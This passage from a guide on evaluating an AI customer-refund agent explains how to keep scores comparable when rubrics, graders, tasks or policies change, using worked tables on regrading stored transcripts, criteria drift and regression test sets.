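Several of these can be true at once. With the records, the shop should be able to tell them apart by rerunning the old check on the 60 conversations. If the check catches those conversations, it was sound and the problem lies in the tasks, a later change or the decision to release. If it doesn't, a person should grade the same conversations using the written criteria, which will show whether the fault is in the criteria or in how the grader applied them.

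The shop may also have been unlucky. If the agent had the same 3% failure rate in testing, it had a 22% chance of getting through 50 independent trials without a breach. So if the shop ran only 50 trials, every criterion and verdict could have been right. In that case, the mistake was treating 50 clean trials as proof of 99% compliance, and the people who approved the test should answer for it.

Even a good evaluation leaves some risk. An agent that breaks the cap 1% of the time would meet the shop's threshold and still overpay about 20 customers a month. The support manager should know that number before she releases the agent, and the finance manager should agree that the shop can afford the overpayments.

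They could have avoided most of the risk here, because ordinary code can enforce a $100 cap. The payment tool could add up all refunds on an order and reject any payment that would take the total above the cap. Pan and colleagues found that teams often rely on restrictions like this, such as limiting what an agent can access or requiring approval at critical steps. The support manager should therefore also explain why she released an agent that could overpay.

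The shop should add the limit and turn the 60 conversations into new tests. The finance manager approved the check that failed, so someone else should review its replacement.

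## How can a rubric change while scores stay comparable?

Suppose the shop raises its refund cap from $100 to $150. The right response to the lamp complaint is now to refund the full $140, and the agent no longer has to explain a $40 shortfall. An agent that refunds $100, which was correct last month, now fails. The shop has to change the rubric, but then it can't tell whether this month's agent is better than last month's just by comparing their scores.

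The shop would have to change the rubric eventually even if the cap stayed the same. Agents improve until they pass nearly every task, and customers run into problems that nobody wrote a test for. If the shop never changed anything, its scores would stay comparable but become less useful each year.

### Criteria drift

Grading outputs will probably also make the manager want to change her criteria. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They built a tool in which a model suggests pass-or-fail criteria and writes checks for them while the user marks outputs as good or bad. The tool then keeps the checks that best match the user's marks. Nine practitioners tried it, most of them on a task where a model picks out names, such as those of people and companies, from 100 tweets.

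Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this of only most items. Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. One admitted to twice failing an output that seemed fine, to be consistent with earlier grades.

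Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing the work. They compare their participants to teachers, who revise a rubric as common errors turn up and then regrade the earlier papers. They also doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs, and a new model produces new outputs. This second conclusion is less certain because the sessions were too short for many rounds of revision and didn't cover use in a live product. For the refund agent, the definition of a clear explanation might drift for months, but an identity check is defined by the policy, so its definition shouldn't drift.

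The participants may have changed the proper-noun rule because they realised that "all" was stricter than they needed, or they may have just lowered the standard to what the model could manage. A manager who reads 200 transcripts full of long apologies may likewise stop noticing the apologies. She should relax a criterion only for a reason that doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, such as customer feedback.

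*When Rubrics Backfire*, a later paper, tested natural-looking rubric edits that kept the same criteria and passed the usual validation on benchmarks. Some still reduced the grader's accuracy on the work it was meant to grade by up to 27.9%. So the shop should test a new wording on its own refund conversations and check each kind of complaint separately, because an unchanged average could hide a large error on one of them.

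### Four reasons for a different score

A score can change because the agent, the tasks, the rubric or the grader changed. Zhu's *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* treats a change in the measurement as a separate type of incident from a decline in quality. This distinction is sensible because an engineer who rewrites the agent's instructions to fix a score change that the grader caused will probably make the agent worse.

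The agent can change even if the model doesn't. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* keeps the model the same, gives agents more tools, written skills and specialist sub-agents in stages, and retests them on earlier tasks. Agents sometimes failed tasks they had previously solved. In the worst case, the paper's measure of change on earlier tasks was −34.7%.

Readers can also mistake a difference in test conditions for a difference in ability. PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of a guide to agent evaluation, describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the auditors kept the same OpenAI model but replaced the software around it, accuracy fell by as much as 29.9 points. The gap shrank when agents had more time for each task, so the auditors attribute it to the time limit more than to ability.

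### Regrading stored transcripts

If the shop has kept its old transcripts, it can separate the four causes by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the agent scored 82% in June and 76% in September. Between those dates, the engineers updated the agent, the manager added a criterion against false promises, and the shop switched to a new model grader and added 25 tasks to the original 100. With one trial per task, the results might be as follows.

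| Agent | Tasks | Rubric | Grader | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Original 100 | Old | Old | 82% | |
| June | Original 100 | Old | New | 86% | Grader: +4 |
| June | Original 100 | New | New | 74% | Rubric: −12 |
| September | Original 100 | New | New | 81% | Agent: +7 |
| September | All 125 | New | New | 76% | Tasks: −5 |

The published score fell by 6 points, but the agent did 7 points better when everything else was the same. The shop can work this out by regrading the 100 stored transcripts twice, then splitting September's results into old and new tasks, without running June's agent again.

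The 7-point difference could still be luck, because with 100 independent trials of each agent, its 95% interval is about ±12 points. The changes due to the grader and the rubric are more certain, at least for these transcripts, because each compares two scores for the same trials. The remaining noise is the grader's inconsistency between runs, which the shop can measure by grading everything twice.

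The order of the steps can also affect how much of the change is attributed to each one. If the shop had changed the rubric first and kept the old grader, the score might have gone from 82% to 73%, then to 74% with the new grader. The combined effect is still −8 percentage points, but the rubric now accounts for −9 and the grader for +1. This happens when the two graders treat the new criterion differently, and reporting both orders is more honest than choosing one.

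Regrading also doesn't show which grader is right. A net gain of 4 points could mean that seven trials went from fail to pass and three from pass to fail. The manager should read those ten transcripts before anyone decides the new grader is better.

Regrading June's transcripts doesn't work for the change in the cap, because that agent was given a $100 cap and grading it against $150 would penalise it for following instructions. If the June version still runs, the shop can give it the new policy and test it again. The shop could also word the criterion as "refunds total no more than the cap in the policy the agent received", which stays valid whatever the cap is. The lamp task still needs a new price, perhaps $190, or it will no longer test whether the agent can explain a partial refund.

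Regrading old runs on a new criterion sometimes requires evidence that the shop never saved. The shop should therefore store the final database and any files the agent produced along with each transcript, because it can't regrade a run from its old score alone.

### When the grader changes

SWE Atlas recommends keeping the same version of a model grader, which avoids many of these problems. *Learning to Judge* (2026) found that each model graded consistently, but different models graded differently. However, a supplier may withdraw the old version, and a grader that is never updated keeps its faults. The shop should have the old and new graders mark the same stored transcripts while both are still available.

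tianpan.co's *LLM-as-Judge Drift* (2026), an engineering blog post, makes a good point about which changes teams notice. If a new grader lowers the scores, someone investigates. If it raises them in the same week that the engineers changed the agent, everyone assumes the agent improved, and the team may find out only when customers complain. The post offers an argument rather than data, but it gives the shop a good reason to regrade after every change of grader, including those that produce good news.

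People's standards also change. *The Eval Rubric Pulled By Two Drift Vectors* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that human graders get tired, become pickier or leave, and recommends holding either the people or the model fixed while measuring the other.

A scheduled recheck can do this with little work. Every three months, the manager could grade 30 recent transcripts and regrade 20 from June without seeing her old grades. The model grades the same 50. If its grades on the June transcripts have changed, something about the model or its instructions is different. If hers have changed, her standard has probably changed, and she should decide which version she wants. If neither set of grades has changed much but she and the model agree less on the recent transcripts, the agent is probably doing something the rubric doesn't cover. Twenty transcripts are enough to reveal a large shift, but not a small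 one.

Anthropic says occasional human review is enough once a grading system is robust. The shop should also recheck the grader after every change to it, because the old agreement figures no longer apply.

### Version numbers and a record of changes

Scores can be compared across rubric changes only if people know which rubric produced each score. The agent, tasks, rubric and grader each need a version number, and every published score should list all four. The grader's version should cover both its model and its instructions.

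*harbor-hf*, a tool for running benchmarks, won't start unless the user specifies the exact versions of the code, models and benchmark. It also requires a digest of each task, a short code calculated from the task's contents. If someone corrects a single digit in a task's policy document, the digest changes, so the old and new versions can't be mistaken for the same task.

The record of changes should contain the old and new wording, the reason, the effect on the stored transcripts and the name of the approver, who shouldn't be the person proposing the change. For the criterion on false promises, the reason might be a complaint from a customer who waited a month for the other $40. The recorded effect would be that the new criterion lowered June's score from 86% to 74% with the new grader. Shankar and colleagues suggest borrowing software development's "pull request", in which one person proposes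 a change and a colleague reviews it before it takes effect.

This record is also useful to outsiders. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, the guide that PyTorchKR summarises, Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman (2026) of Hugging Face argue that open methods and code make evaluations easier to examine and build on. They accept that developers may need to protect the test questions, but according to PyTorchKR they want the grading method, the software and the reasons behind the tasks to be public. They cite a finding that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one source. For nearly all pairs, then, readers have no second result that might reveal a change in the grading.

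The guide recommends testing an evaluation before running any models on it, and gives an example from a physics laboratory. The agent has to fit curves to the peaks in measurements of graphene, a form of carbon, and use the ratio of two peaks to estimate how defective each sample is. A script that read the peak heights without fitting any curves got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so Ghosh and colleagues added a check on the fitted values for each peak.

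The shop should keep scripts like that one and rerun them after every revision. Otherwise, an engineer who later simplifies the grader could easily remove the check that blocks the shortcut. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) also recommends control submissions and a pilot that compares the grader with human judges.

Ghosh and colleagues advise reading transcripts before drawing conclusions from a score. In their own results, for example, gpt-oss-120b failed 13 trials, 11 because it produced no results file and only two because of a bad fit. Changing the tolerance on the fits would have altered the standard without addressing most of the failures.

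### Adding new tasks and retiring old ones

Failures in use are a good source of new tasks, and Anthropic suggests that 20 to 50 simple tasks are enough to start with. For example, after the refund agent overpaid 60 customers, the shop turned those conversations into tests. But these tests are biased against the current agent because they all come from conversations it handled wrongly. Another agent might score better on them without being better overall.

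Tasks added after a failure can also make the next version look better than it is. Suppose the agent handles a request for a second refund correctly 70% of the time. It fails once, and the shop adds that conversation to the tests. Even if the engineers' changes have no effect, the agent will pass the new task in about 70% of trials, and they may think they have fixed the problem. The shop should run the current version on each new task several times before anyone tries to improve the agent.

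Old tasks cause the opposite problem. When an agent passes nearly everything, a benchmark is *saturated*, and further improvement hardly shows in the score. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, which makes code review software. Qodo was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because its single-attempt coding tests missed the model's gains on longer, more complex work, so it built a new evaluation for agents.

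Steunebrink recommends tasks near the limit of what the best agents can do. That limit moves quickly, as it did on SWE-Bench Pro, so a benchmark that follows this advice has to keep replacing its tasks.

Anthropic's solution is to keep two sets of tasks. A *capability set* measures progress on tasks the agent still struggles with. A *regression set* contains tasks the agent should already be able to do, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%. Once the agent reliably solves a capability task, the team moves it to the regression set to detect updates that break something. A regression set should catch failures like those in EvoHarnessBench.

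Moving tasks out of the capability set changes the agent's score even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent passes 35 of 50 capability tasks, or 70%, including 30 that it now solves every time. Moving those 30 to the regression set leaves 20 capability tasks, of which the agent passes 5, so its score drops to 25%. To compare it with earlier versions, the shop can recalculate their scores on the same 20 tasks from the stored verdicts, without running or regrading anything.

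The regression set needs a rule for isolated failures. If the set has 200 tasks and the agent has an independent 99% chance of passing each one, the agent has an 87% chance of failing at least one. The shop could rerun most failed tasks before it investigates, but a payment to an unverified customer should hold up the release straight away.

At the other extreme, a task that nobody solves may be broken. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* selected 82 tasks from 6,627 candidates, and its developers say the difficult part was telling hard tasks from broken ones, such as tasks whose instructions and grading code conflict. The shop should read its unsolved tasks before deciding whether to keep them as a challenge or retire them. It should also retire tasks that depend on an old policy, but it should not retire a test of the identity check just because every agent passes it.

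### When to start a new series

A team can change its rubric without starting a new series of scores if it can restate the old results under the new version.

| Change | Treatment of the scores |
|---|---|
| New wording that leaves the verdicts on stored transcripts the same | Continue the series. |
| A new gate or new weights | Recalculate old scores from the stored verdicts. |
| A new criterion that the old agent was already supposed to meet | Regrade the old transcripts and publish revised scores. |
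| A new grader | Regrade with both graders, have a person check the disagreements, and publish revised scores. |
| Extra tasks | Continue the old series on the original tasks and report the new tasks separately. |
| A policy that changes the right answer | Start a new series, unless the old agents can be tested again. |
| Missing transcripts, or a different purpose for the evaluation | Start a new series. |

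The first row depends on having enough relevant transcripts. If a new wording changes none of 100 randomly chosen verdicts, it could still change up to about 3% of all verdicts, at 95% confidence. That may be fine for a criterion about a message's tone, but not for one with a 99% threshold.

Removing the faulty airline tasks from τ-bench nearly doubled the same models' average pass^5. A developer who compared a new agent's score on the corrected tasks with an old agent's score on the original ones could therefore mistake the correction for progress. Princeton lists the corrected set separately, which makes that mistake less likely. Regrading couldn't have fully repaired SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned, because some models had already trained on its tasks and solutions.

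When the shop starts a new series, it should score the current agent on both versions at least once and publish both scores. It shouldn't use the difference between them to convert other agents' old scores, because the same change can affect each agent differently. The criterion against false promises lowered the score of June's agent by 12 points, but it wouldn't lower the score of an agent that never promised anything.
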